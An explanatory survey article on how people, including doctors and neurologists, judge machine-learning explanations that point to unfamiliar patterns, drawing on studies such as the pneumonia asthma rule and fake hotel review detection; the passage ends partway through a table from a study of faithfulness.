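# How people respond when a model's explanation shows patterns they do not know

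## What it means for an explanation to go beyond what the user knows

A machine-learning model finds patterns in past cases and uses them to produce an output for a new one, such as a diagnosis, a house price or a chess move. Many models do this through calculations too long or complex for a person to follow. Developers therefore often attach an explanation, which is any account of why the model gave a particular output, hoping that seeing the reasons will help people tell good advice from bad.

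An explanation is easiest to judge when its reasons are familiar. A radiologist who sees a highlighted patch on an X-ray can check whether it looks like a tumour. Sometimes, though, an explanation points to an unfamiliar pattern, one that the user did not know and cannot confirm from their own knowledge. For example, a model might treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in a patient with pneumonia. Such a pattern may be a discovery, a quirk of the data, or something the model does not use at all. Researchers have studied how doctors, chess grandmasters, students and online participants respond to unfamiliar patterns, and how often they respond well.

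### Explanations and how people take them

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed over 100 papers on people who make decisions with a model's help. They found these main forms of explanation in use:

| Form | What the user sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | A weight for each input | Lot size and number of rooms count for much in a house price, distance to a school for little |
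| Highlights or heat map | The words or image regions that mattered most | Red shading over one corner of a chest X-ray |
| Rule | An if-then statement | If the house has four bedrooms and a garden, predict a high price |
| Similar cases | Past cases with known outcomes | Three comparable houses and what each sold for |
| Counterfactual | A change that would alter the output | The bank would have granted the loan had the applicant earned $10,000 more |
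| Written rationale | A reason in ordinary language | "You should take a test because you feel ill and met someone infected" |
| The whole of a simple model | A graph, tree or worksheet | A curve of predicted risk against age |

Some explanations come directly from the model's calculation. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights already explain it. A deep neural network has no such short list of weights. LIME, a common tool, fits a small linear model that imitates the network near a single case, and the user reads that model's weights instead.

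Trust and reliance are different responses to an explanation. Trust is a user's belief that the model is right or dependable, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is whether the user follows the model's output. A doctor may rate a system highly and still order her own test, while a tired clerk may think little of a system and accept everything it recommends. Lai and colleagues caution that subjective and objective measures may capture different things, namely attitudes and behaviour. More trust or reliance is not always better. Overreliance means following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Trust is calibrated when it is higher where the model is right and lower where it is wrong.

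An explanation's plausibility can similarly differ from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how well an explanation fits what its reader already believes, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows how far the two can differ. It examines text classifiers built in two parts, a selector that picks out some words and a predictor that gives a verdict from those words alone. Many researchers accept the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably had no other input. But suppose a film review calls a movie about the history of Iran interesting and adds that the writer was disappointed it was so short. The selector may reach a verdict from the word "Iran" and then pass on the word "disappointed" only because it will lead the predictor to the same verdict.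 A reader would find "disappointed" a good reason for the verdict, even though the selector based it on "Iran".

That example is invented, but Jacovi and Goldberg also tested real classifiers. They tried to recover each classifier's prediction from the positions of the selected words alone. On film reviews, where guessing would score 50%, they reached 69% for one design and 54% for another. They note that this does not prove that the predictor used the positions. It does mean that the design does not guarantee that the predictor ignored them.

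Users who do not know the right answer can judge an explanation by little except its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a user who expected a model to use meaningful words and trusted it less because it highlighted punctuation. That check is sensible when the user's expectations are sound, but a strange explanation is much weaker evidence of a fault when the model may have found something the user has missed.

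### Emulation and discovery

How suspicious people should be of a strange explanation depends on the task. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) divides the uses of machine learning into emulating and discovering. In an emulation task, the model imitates judgements that people already make well, such as whether a photograph contains a person. Human annotators supply the correct answers, so human performance is the ceiling, and researchers who see a model beat it usually suspect that the model has merely fitted the peculiarities of its dataset. In a discovery task, the correct answer does not depend on human judgement, and people do not fully know how to find it. For example, whether a defendant released on bail will commit another crime depends on what the defendant later does, not on what the judge expected.

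Their own experiments used a discovery task, detecting fake hotel reviews. The dataset held 800 genuine reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and 800 fakes, which paid online workers had written by imagining a stay. According to the 2021 survey, people do barely better than chance at spotting such deception. A simple linear model classified 86.3% of unseen reviews correctly. One of its cues was the word "Chicago", which appears more often in the fakes. Lai, Liu and Tan suggest that someone imagining a visit tends to name the city, while a real guest would name particular places. This reason is easy to grasp once stated, but a reader who saw only the word "Chicago" shaded red would have trouble guessing it.

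Unfamiliar patterns belong mainly to discovery tasks, where the outcomes carry information that no annotator put there. In emulation tasks such as labeling photographs, people use cues they can mostly see for themselves, and a model can match them without using any others. A strange explanation then suggests a bug, and Lai, Liu and Tan see finding bugs as the main use of explanations in emulation. In a discovery task, a cue that makes no sense to the user may be what lets the model outperform them. It may also be spurious, and Lai and colleagues in their survey identify telling valid counterintuitive patterns from spurious ones as a central problem of such tasks.

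Lai, Liu and Tan treat the division between emulation and discovery as a continuum, on which a model that emulates experts can still produce discoveries for novices. Experts can also face both kinds of task. The survey counts judging a heart rate against existing standards as emulation for a doctor, but detecting prostate cancer in an MRI scan as discovery, because the doctor has no direct access to the truth. Odd cues also appear in emulation tasks. Jacovi and Goldberg could partly predict their classifiers' outputs on film reviews from the number of commas, dashes and capital letters in the selected words.

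Data mining research in the 1990s sought patterns that were new as well as understandable. One medical grant from that decade, for example, aimed to suggest clinical policies that seem cost-effective and "underutilized" (abstract reproduced on Grantome, a database of research grants). Later work on explanation, by contrast, often tested models by whether they fit common sense. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) describes how researchers collected people's reasons for a label and then scored machine explanations against them, as if the human reasons were the correct answers. Tan doubts that they should be treated this way, since people can often give the right label without being able to say how they reached it. On a discovery task, this method also gives low scores to explanations that report something new, because they don't match the reasons people gave.

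### The asthma rule

The grant paid for a pneumonia study, led from the University of Pittsburgh, that produced a much-discussed unfamiliar pattern. The researchers wanted to identify patients who could safely recover at home, which would cost less and suit the patients better. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. The researchers built the models on 9,847 cases and tested them on the other 4,352.

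One method, described by Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, produced if-then rules. They hoped for a model that a physician could work through on paper, and they required that no more than about 1% of the patients it labelled low risk should die. On one of the project's datasets, the method produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of death than pneumonia patients in general.

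*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that learned from patient data that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually admitted asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. But the model had no information about why they survived. A doctor who acted on the rule would have sent asthmatics home, withdrawing the care that produced the pattern.

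Put in terms of probability, the records showed that

P(death | asthma, usual care) < P(death | no asthma, usual care).

The decision whether to admit an asthmatic patient depends on a different quantity, P(death | asthma, treated at home), and records of hospital patients contain no direct evidence about it. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote that because their database contained only inpatients, any model built from it relies on the assumption that patients who rarely die in hospital would not die more often at home. That assumption fails for asthma, and the failure would have produced the error their 1% standard was meant to prevent.

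The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor.) The team still decided not to use the networks on patients. They reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the networks had surely found it too. They could repair that fault, for instance by retraining without asthmatics, but they worried about similar faults that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy is protective. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single weight that a person could find and change.

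Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a more accurate model that people could still read. It calculates a risk score by adding up separate terms:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature such as age or temperature, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. A patient at the baseline has roughly a 10% chance of dying. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the score, and one point raises that chance to about 23%. Because each term is separate, an expert can inspect, redraw or delete it. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, as did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care also explained these two patterns, and recommended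 further investigation before anyone used those terms.

### Four things an unfamiliar pattern may be

An unfamiliar pattern may be real and usable. For example, the word "Chicago" helps to identify fake reviews that the model has not seen, if they come from the same dataset. This does not show how much the word would help with reviews written by paid fraudsters or reviews of hotels in another city.

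A pattern may be real in the data but misleading as a guide to action, as the asthma rule is. Whether it misleads depends on the action. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, points out that an insurer who wants to forecast deaths should keep the asthma term, because asthmatics will continue to receive intensive care and the term will make the forecast more accurate. Only someone deciding who gets that care has to remove the term.

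A pattern may also be an accident of the dataset. In the 2015 pneumonia model, the risk of death appears to fall after the age of 100. Caruana and colleagues think this is probably overfitting, meaning that the model has fitted noise, because very few patients were over 95 and the margins of error are wide enough to allow a flat line. They also mention another possible explanation, that people who reach such an age may be unusually robust. A "spurious pattern" is any regularity that holds in the training data by accident or through a hidden cause and fails elsewhere, so the term covers the asthma rule and also this dip, if it is an accident.

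Finally, the model may not use the pattern that the explanation shows. The word "disappointed" in the film review looks like the reason for the verdict, but the selector had already determined it from something else. This can't happen with Caruana's additive model, because the curves on the screen are the calculation itself. An explanation that comes from a separate procedure does not guarantee that the model uses the pattern shown.

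A user looking at an explanation often cannot tell which of these four it shows. The age curve in the pneumonia model also jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 may be due to retirement and the changes in activity and health insurance that come with it. They suggest that the jump at 86 may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or that it may be an artefact, and they propose training on another sample to see whether it persists. In later slides, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) warns about jumps at round numbers in general, which he almost always attributes to human, social or policy effects.

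The asthma rule was easier to catch, for reasons that do not always hold. It was a readable sentence, it contradicted the doctors' firm belief that asthma is a serious risk in pneumonia, and the doctors knew enough about hospital practice to see how the contradiction could have arisen. Even so, Caruana recalls that when the team raised the rule at a project meeting, the doctors thought carefully and said it was "probably" a true pattern. This was an informed judgement that nobody tested with an experiment. The jump at 86 contradicted no such belief, and its cause remained unresolved.

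## What an unfamiliar pattern can tell the user about the model

The doctors on the pneumonia project could question the asthma rule because they knew how hospitals treat asthmatics, which the rule did not mention. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) argues that this dependence on outside knowledge is general. A model's explanation can teach people about the model, but whether it teaches them anything about the world or the model's mistakes depends on what they already know.

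### The true rule, the model's rule and the error

Their argument covers tasks in which every case has one correct label, and it starts from three functions:

- f is the true rule, so f(x) is the correct label for case x.
- g is the model's rule, so g(x) is the model's prediction for that case.
- z is the error, with z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise.

For the fake hotel reviews, f is each review's true origin, g is the classifier's prediction, and z equals 1 for the roughly 14% of unseen reviews that the linear model misclassified.

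These functions exist whether or not anyone understands them. A user approximates them when she judges what the right answer is, what the model will output, and whether the model is wrong. Her approximations depend on H, her intuitions about the task, which may be mistaken. H might include the knowledge that tumours look dark on a certain kind of scan, or the belief that older defendants reoffend less often. It excludes general abilities, such as telling the colours of a heat map apart.

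When there are only two labels, a user who knows which of the model's predictions are wrong also knows every correct label. If the classifier labels a review "fake" and the user knows that this is wrong, the review must be genuine.

An explanation E comes from g. LIME and counterfactuals, for example, use the network's outputs and not the true answers. For someone who already has the case x and the model g, the explanation therefore adds nothing about the correct label Y:

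P(Y | x, g, E) = P(Y | x, g)

The same holds for the model's error. Chen and colleagues derive two theorems from this. When the user cannot see the model's prediction, an explanation can help her guess it. When she can see the prediction, an explanation cannot improve her understanding of the task's true decision boundary (f) or the model's error (z) unless she brings intuitions of her own (H). A user with no intuitions does best to copy the model, so on a discovery task the user and model together cannot outperform the model alone.

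Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic. A heat map highlights "basketball" in an article that the model has labelled as sport. The alien can learn that the model associates the string with that label, but it cannot tell whether the article is about sport. A developer who reads English can, which is why explanations help in debugging. She already knows how articles should be labelled (f), the explanation shows her part of how the model labels them (g), and she can compare the two to find the model's errors (z).

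On a discovery task, the user knows f only in part, so she has to rely on her intuitions to judge the model. She may judge that it relies on something irrelevant, such as a defendant's race, or that it uses a relevant feature in the wrong direction, such as treating more education as a sign that a defendant will reoffend. If these judgements tend to be correct, she will distrust the model more often when it is wrong.

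This condition is harder to meet when the patterns are unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues describe the word "Chicago" in two ways. In one passage, it is a cue that people recognise as irrelevant to deception, so a verdict based on it is more likely to be wrong. In another, it is a counterintuitive cue that may teach people something new about how fake reviews differ from real ones. Readers who followed the advice in the first passage could reject correct verdicts because of a mistaken intuition about the word.

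Chen and colleagues suggest that developers include information about f and z in the explanation. For example, a system might add that the model is right 90% of the time (a figure they made up) when "Chicago" is an important feature. A user can act on that statement without any view on why the word matters.

### Assumptions that practice breaks

The limit on what explanations can teach applies only to those that come from g alone, such as heat maps and LIME weights. It doesn't apply to similar past cases shown with their real outcomes, because those outcomes come from f. Someone who reads what three comparable houses sold for learns something about house prices even if the model is worthless.

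The theory also assumes that the prediction is the best information available from g. But a system that prints only "fake" or "genuine" doesn't show how close its score came to the other verdict. A heat map in which the evidence for each side nearly balances would reveal a close call. A user could then flag that review for a second look without knowing anything about hotels or deception.

The main argument covers a single case and a user whose beliefs do not change. Real users see many cases, and some later learn the outcomes, which give them evidence about f that does not come from the model. Chen and colleagues discuss repeated use in an appendix and find the same limit, but the user they describe sees only what the model produces.

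In all these respects, real users may learn more than the theory allows. They may also learn less, for example if an unfaithful explanation leaves them with a false idea of g. Chen and colleagues also assume that people process information rationally, and explicitly leave out psychological biases.

### Removing and contradicting people's intuitions

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment, which they present as support for their emphasis on intuitions, not as a test of the theorems. They recruited 242 American adults online and asked each to judge from profiles listing age and level of education whether eight people earned more or less than $50,000 a year. Participants also saw a prediction presented as an AI's and an explanation that highlighted one of the two features as the key factor. The researchers wrote the predictions and explanations themselves, without using a real model, so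 that they could control how well each one fitted people's intuitions.

They expected most people to believe that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. Of the 136 participants who saw the features by name, 70 held these beliefs, and the results below come from them. Each profile described either a person in their mid-twenties with a master's degree or a person in their late forties who had left education after middle school. The table describes the young graduate, but the agreement figures are averages over both kinds of profile.

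| Prediction for the young graduate | Highlighted feature | How it fits the participants' beliefs | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $50,000 | Education | Right feature, right direction | 90.71% |
| Over $50,000 | Age | Wrong feature, wrong direction | 83.57% |
| Under $50,000 | Age | Wrong feature, right direction | 25.00% |
| Under $50,000 | Education | Right feature, wrong direction | 22.14% |

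Only the comparison between 90.71% and 83.57% agreement isolates the effect of the explanation, because only the reason given for the prediction differs. An odd reason for an expected answer reduced agreement by about 7 percentage points (p = 0.017). The much lower figures of 25.00% and 22.14% do not show that strange explanations reduced agreement, because participants would have guessed the opposite of those predictions anyway. Chen and colleagues point out that the same figures could have arisen if everyone had ignored the explanations.

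Most of the 7-point drop came from the young graduate. The percentages for each profile imply that 60 of the 70 participants accepted a high income for the graduate when the AI pointed to education, and 52 when it pointed to age. For the older person with little schooling, the numbers were 67 and 65. In this task, people seem to have judged the AI's answer far more than its reason.

To remove intuitions altogether, Chen and colleagues gave another 106 participants the same profiles with the labels "feature A" and "feature B", each with a number between 0 and 1. They report that this group agreed with the AI 70.64% of the time, against 54.32% for everyone who saw the real names, and conclude that people rely on a model when they have no other basis for judgment. However, their appendix lists the group's agreement for each of eight types of profile, and these rates range from 39% to 49%, averaging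 about 45%. The paper does not explain the difference. If the lower figures are right, people agreed with the AI less often when the names were hidden, so this half of the experiment is weak evidence until someone resolves the discrepancy.

### How far an unfamiliar pattern should lower belief

Probabilities make it possible to state what H contributes. The following numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration.

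Suppose a user thinks there is a 0.7 chance that what a model has learned is real, meaning that it will hold for new cases. She then sees an explanation that points to an unfamiliar pattern. In a task that people understand well, real learning would seldom produce such a surprise, perhaps 5% of the time, while false learning would produce one 40% of the time. Bayes' rule gives her new belief:

P(real | unfamiliar) = (0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.40) = 0.035 / 0.155 ≈ 0.23

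In a discovery task, real learning would turn up unfamiliar patterns much more often, say 30% of the time. With the other numbers unchanged, the probability that the pattern is real is 0.21 / 0.33, or about 0.64. The same strange explanation is therefore strong evidence against the model in a well-understood task but weak evidence against it in a discovery task. A user who judges both tasks the same way will dismiss discoveries that are more likely real than not.

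Suppose someone then checks the pattern on fresh data, using a test that real patterns pass 90% of the time and false ones pass 10% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds in favour of the pattern by nine, and a failure divides them by nine.

| Belief that the learning is real | Well-understood task | Discovery task |
|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| After an unfamiliar pattern | 0.23 | 0.64 |
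| After the pattern passes the check | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| After the pattern fails the check | 0.03 | 0.16 |

From the explanation, the user learns only that the pattern is unfamiliar. The rates of 5%, 30% and 40% come from her own knowledge of the task, H. The alien doesn't know whether real or false learning is more likely to highlight "basketball", so it would have to treat the two rates as equal, and its belief would stay at 0.7. But the check on fresh data would change the alien's belief too, because it adds new observations of f.

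A familiar explanation deserves less weight than people might expect. With the same numbers, a model that has learned something false still shows a familiar pattern 60% of the time. Seeing a familiar pattern therefore raises the belief that the model has learned something true from 0.70 to only about 0.79 in the well-understood task and 0.73 in the discovery task.

The calculation depends on the assumed rates, and the 10% is the easiest to get wrong. New records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the asthma pattern, because the same intensive care would have produced it again. A test rejects most false patterns only if the new data lack whatever created them.

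### What an explanation is worth to a decision

The user in the Bayesian example wants to know whether the model has learned something real. A doctor also has to choose what to do, and Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation by how much it improves such choices. They begin with an ideal decision-maker who knows how every combination of inputs relates to the outcome and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. If this person sees information V, her average payoff is

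R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | V ] ]

where a is an action, s is the true state of the world and u(a, s) is the payoff. For each thing she might see, she finds the best action, and R(V) is the average over all of them. Without any information she has to take the same action every time, and she earns R(∅). The value of the information is R(V) − R(∅).

Guo and colleagues give the example of a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. The doctor scores 1 for a biopsy if the disease is present and 0 if it is not, and scores 0.5 for leaving the patient alone. A doctor who knows only the overall rate of disease must treat all patients alike. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated that making perfect use of each patient's data would raise the average score by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what the doctor would score without it.

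Adding an explanation to the data raises the ideal payoff by nothing:

R(inputs, prediction, explanation) = R(inputs, prediction)

The explanation is calculated from the inputs and the prediction, so it cannot contain anything about the patient that they lack. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers an explanation assumes that its reader would not make full use of the inputs and prediction without it.

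Neither the alien nor their ideal decision-maker learns anything about the truth from an explanation. The alien cannot interpret it, and the ideal decision-maker has already extracted everything in the inputs. Real users fall between these extremes. Some take in the inputs imperfectly, as when a reader overlooks the word "Chicago". Others form sound beliefs and then choose badly. An explanation may help the inattentive reader find something useful with little effort, but she still needs to know how reliably the word goes with fake reviews, which is a fact about f.

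Guo and colleagues propose measuring three quantities in turn:

- The most that anyone could gain from the inputs, R(inputs) − R(∅).
- The part of that gain that people's unaided decisions leave unused, R(inputs) − R(human decisions).
- The change in real people's results when researchers give them the explanation.

They applied the method to earlier experiments by other researchers. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Their unaided judgements carried little information, so there was much room for improvement. Heat maps raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and similar examples raised it by 8 (4 to 11). Heat maps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Random highlighting contains no information about the model's reasons, so an improvement in accuracy does not show that people learned from the content of an explanation.

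In another experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive, which most readers can do unaided. Four kinds of explanation, including one written by experts, changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues had found that these explanations contained almost no information that people were not already using. Explanations could therefore help in the deception task, where people know little, but that lack of knowledge also makes it hard for them to tell a good explanation from a random one.

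### Whether tested accuracy can replace understanding

A user who cannot judge an unfamiliar pattern could set the explanation aside and ask how often the model has been right. Authors in medical ethics disagree about whether that record is enough. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) analysed 34 publications from a May 2024 search and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time.

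The review identifies London as the leading advocate of accuracy. He argues that medicine's knowledge of causes is patchy and that careful testing is often more reliable than the theories meant to explain its results. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually proved them wrong. Others in the review point out that doctors prescribe metformin and many antidepressants without fully knowing how they work. If a less accurate model misses more disease, preferring it because people can understand it harms patients. London also defends the asthma prediction as correct for patients who receive standard care.

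By this argument, the lack of a good explanation for why an unfamiliar pattern holds is no reason to reject it once it has passed a proper test, and a good explanation is no substitute for that test.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, add an objection to explanations themselves. Suppose a program draws a heat map to show how a skin-cancer classifier reached its verdict. The doctor believes the map shows how the classifier works, but her only evidence is the map itself. The program may have ignored variables that matter, and she cannot inspect it or the classifier. Durán and Jongsma conclude that such tools move the problem without solving it. They would base trust on reliability, which people can establish from outside the algorithm, a position they call computational reliabilism.

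Their objection is strongest against explanations from a separate procedure and much weaker against a readable model such as Caruana's. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, defends the separate procedures too, arguing that even an approximation can improve users' working knowledge of a black box and make clinicians who use one more accurate.

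Durán and Jongsma argue that a reliable result can justify a belief, but that the doctor must still deliberate about which action is desirable. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of their arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, starting with this gap between a justified belief and a justified action. Durán and Jongsma reply in *Response to our reviewers* that the most prominent worry their critics share is about the merits of computational reliabilism.

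In practice, a model's test results also may not hold for new patients. Blackman and Veerapen quote other authors who contrast models with drugs. Doctors often assume that a drug's effect in a trial will hold outside it, but a model may do much worse in another hospital in the same city. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during training, but in a Thai hospital it could not grade many images because of poor lighting.

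Blackman and Veerapen respond that this is about the quality of the model and its training data, which developers can disclose without explaining individual outputs. A doctor can then compare her patient with the people in the data. They add that a wrong answer can come with an explanation that looks rational, so explanations do not guarantee that a model will work elsewhere.

Their response works for differences that someone thought to record, such as age or ethnicity, but less well for unrecorded ones, which an explanation may reveal. Further tests on reviews of the same 20 Chicago hotels would never expose the classifier's dependence on the word "Chicago". A reader who saw the word highlighted would expect trouble with hotels in Boston, because she would see that g depends on the word and know that it will be missing from reviews there. She could predict this without knowing whether the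 cue is valid in Chicago.

An accuracy figure is also an average, so it gives limited help when a doctor and a model disagree about one patient. Some authors in the review fear that the doctor cannot resolve such a disagreement by reasoning, while others argue that an explanation would help show whether the doctor or the model is mistaken. Blackman and Veerapen are less concerned, because they expect doctors to treat the model as one consultation among several. They compare its output to clinical guidelines, which doctors follow or set aside depending on the case. About half of the recommendations in those guidelines rest on expert opinion without direct evidence.

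Blackman and Veerapen also offer a mathematical argument that demanding explanations can reduce a model's accuracy but never improve it. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall. This is correct, but the loss may be zero. The review reports that Rudin denies that deep learning models necessarily predict better than interpretable ones. The argument also doesn't cover what doctors do with a prediction. Other authors in the review note that a more accurate diagnosis does not automatically lead to healthier patients.

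The review discusses discovery only briefly. Supporters of explanations say that the correlations they expose may be real, previously unknown biological relationships. Critics cite drugs that doctors gave after heart attacks to prevent fatal heart rhythm disturbances. According to the accepted mechanism, the drugs should have worked, but they increased deaths from these disturbances. Blackman and Veerapen accept that explanations may reveal new relationships, but note that researchers can also find them by studying how a black box's outputs change with its inputs. They consider discovery secondary because clinical tools exist to help patients.

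They conclude that the arguments so far count against black boxes that make decisions on their own, but do not show that doctors who make the final decision need an explanation. Part of their reasoning resembles the theorem of Chen and colleagues. A doctor with other knowledge of the case can weigh a model's recommendation without an explanation, although one might help. Without such knowledge, the doctor could not assess the explanation and would have to rely on the model's record in testing, as with a black box. But few doctors know so little. Even one who has never heard that a certain blood value predicts death may know which patients get that test, and this can be enough to suspect that the pattern reflects the hospital's practices instead of the disease.

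## How experts judge explanations that depart from their knowledge

Experts are best placed to notice that a model relies on something odd, but they also have the most beliefs that a new pattern could contradict. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, measured the effect of such contradictions by asking neurologists to rate machine-learned rules for detecting early dementia.

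### Rules that run the wrong way

Most people with dementia do not see a doctor about their memory until four years after the symptoms begin, and community physicians often miss the early stages. Doctors can screen for dementia with short tests in which the patient might give the date, say the months backwards or remember a name and address for a few minutes. They usually add up the errors and compare the total with a threshold.

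*Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 1997) used records of patients' answers to each question, along with their age, sex and education. Several kinds of learned model had classified these patients more accurately than the threshold did. Rules seemed the most practical kind because clinic staff can follow them step by step, but some rules made little medical sense. One rule labelled a patient normal if she had more than five years of education, did not know the date and did not know the name of a nearby street.

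Doctors see not knowing the date as a sign of impairment. Pazzani and colleagues therefore changed the program so that it could use each piece of information only in the expected direction. The user specifies that more errors, greater age and less schooling point towards impairment, and the program skips any condition that conflicts with this. For example, it can use fewer than two mistakes in recalling the address as a sign that a patient is normal, but it cannot use more than two mistakes that way.

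They ran both versions 50 times, each time training on 210 patients and testing on another 105. For the ratings, they generated 16 sets of rules with each version and printed each set on its own sheet. Two neurologists read the sheets in random order and rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each set when screening patients.

| | Unrestricted rules | Rules restricted to the expected direction |
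|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Conditions per set of rules | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| Conditions in the unexpected direction | 2.13 | 0 |
| First neurologist's average rating | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Second neurologist's average rating | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Both neurologists preferred the restricted rules by more than two points (p < 0.001 for each). Their ratings also correlated more strongly with the number of wrong-way conditions (0.43 and 0.62 in absolute value) than with the total number of conditions (0.21 and 0.02).

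The sample was only two people. The first had worked on the project for about a year and knew that it aimed to produce comprehensible rules. The second had no connection with the project, yet the gap between this neurologist's own ratings was almost as large. The second neurologist still gave the restricted rules only 2.38 out of 10, so agreement with medical expectations was far from enough to make them acceptable. A later journal article, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), added a second dataset, on the risk of intellectual disability. The restricted rules were again at least as accurate, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

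The neurologists had good reason for their preference. The program chooses the later conditions in a rule from the few patients who satisfy the earlier ones. With so few patients, a wrong diagnosis or a patient's lucky guess at the day of the week can make a useless condition look informative. Several conditions also often fit the data equally well. Murphy and Pazzani had earlier found more than 25,000 decision trees consistent with the same 20 training examples. When so many models fit, a doctor can pick one that makes sense without losing measurable accuracy.

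Pazzani and colleagues also reversed the restriction, so that the program had to treat greater age, for instance, as a sign of being normal. Accuracy fell significantly, to 88.1%, which indicates that the medical expectations contained real information about the patients. But the rules learned this way were still more accurate than the decision trees from C4.5, a standard program (86.7%). Accuracy on this dataset was therefore a poor guide to whether a model made medical sense.

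### Plausibility and accuracy as separate properties

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, argue that models can differ in plausibility even when they are equally good at telling cases apart. They define plausibility as how convincing and acceptable a model is to its user, and distinguish it from comprehensibility and justifiability. A model is more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge. For example, a model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling temperatures on even-numbered days is easy to apply, but it does not fit what people know about the weather.

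Plausibility can also depend on features unrelated to accuracy. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected nearly 3,000 judgements of rules from 390 online participants. They found no evidence that people prefer shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas people preferred longer ones.

Despite these results, plausibility can still be some evidence of accuracy. In the dementia data, reversing the medical expectations reduced accuracy. But neither property is a substitute for the other, so developers have to test a model to find out whether it is right and ask doctors whether they will accept it.

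The definition of justifiability also separates two kinds of unfamiliar pattern. Some contradict what the expert believes, as the rule about not knowing the date does. Others violate no constraint because they concern something the expert has no belief about, such as a blood marker that nobody has studied. The neurologists' ratings show how experts respond to contradictions, but experts may be much more open to patterns they have no beliefs about. Fürnkranz and colleagues treat justifiability as a prerequisite for plausibility, so on their account a rule that contradicts existing knowledge is implausible even if it is true.

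### Butterflies and chest X-rays

The neurologists read the model itself, so they did not have to ask whether the explanation was faithful to it, as people reading a heat map do. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested whether experts take faithfulness into account in a study of 22 computer science students and 22 doctors.

Participants imagined that a company or regulator had hired them to recommend or reject image classifiers. They worked on three tasks:

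- **Male or female monarch butterflies.** The researchers taught the students how to tell them apart but not the doctors, which made the students the experts.
- **Monarch or viceroy butterflies.** The researchers taught both groups, so everyone was an expert.
- **Pneumonia or a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray.** The researchers taught nobody, so the doctors were the experts.

Each task had four images. Participants classified each image themselves and then saw an explanation, which consisted of a highlighted region and an F-score between 0 and 1. The explanation comes from a simple model of the kind LIME uses. The F-score measures faithfulness as the share of slightly altered versions of the image on which the simple model and the classifier give the same or a similar output.

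Han and colleagues used fictional classifiers. They drew the highlights themselves, either on the relevant part of the image or elsewhere, and assigned very high or very low F-scores, such as 0.95 or 0.05. The four images covered every combination of plausible or implausible highlight and high or low faithfulness. The researchers told participants that each image involved a different model and that every model was 97% accurate. Participants answered on a five-step scale, scored from -2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

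The table gives the average change in this score for the chest X-rays.

| Comparison | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible instead of implausible, when faithful | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| Plausible instead of implausible, when unfaithful | +1.11 | 0 |
| Faithful instead of unfaithful, when plausible | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| Faithful instead of unfaithful, when implausible | +0.11 | +0.09 |

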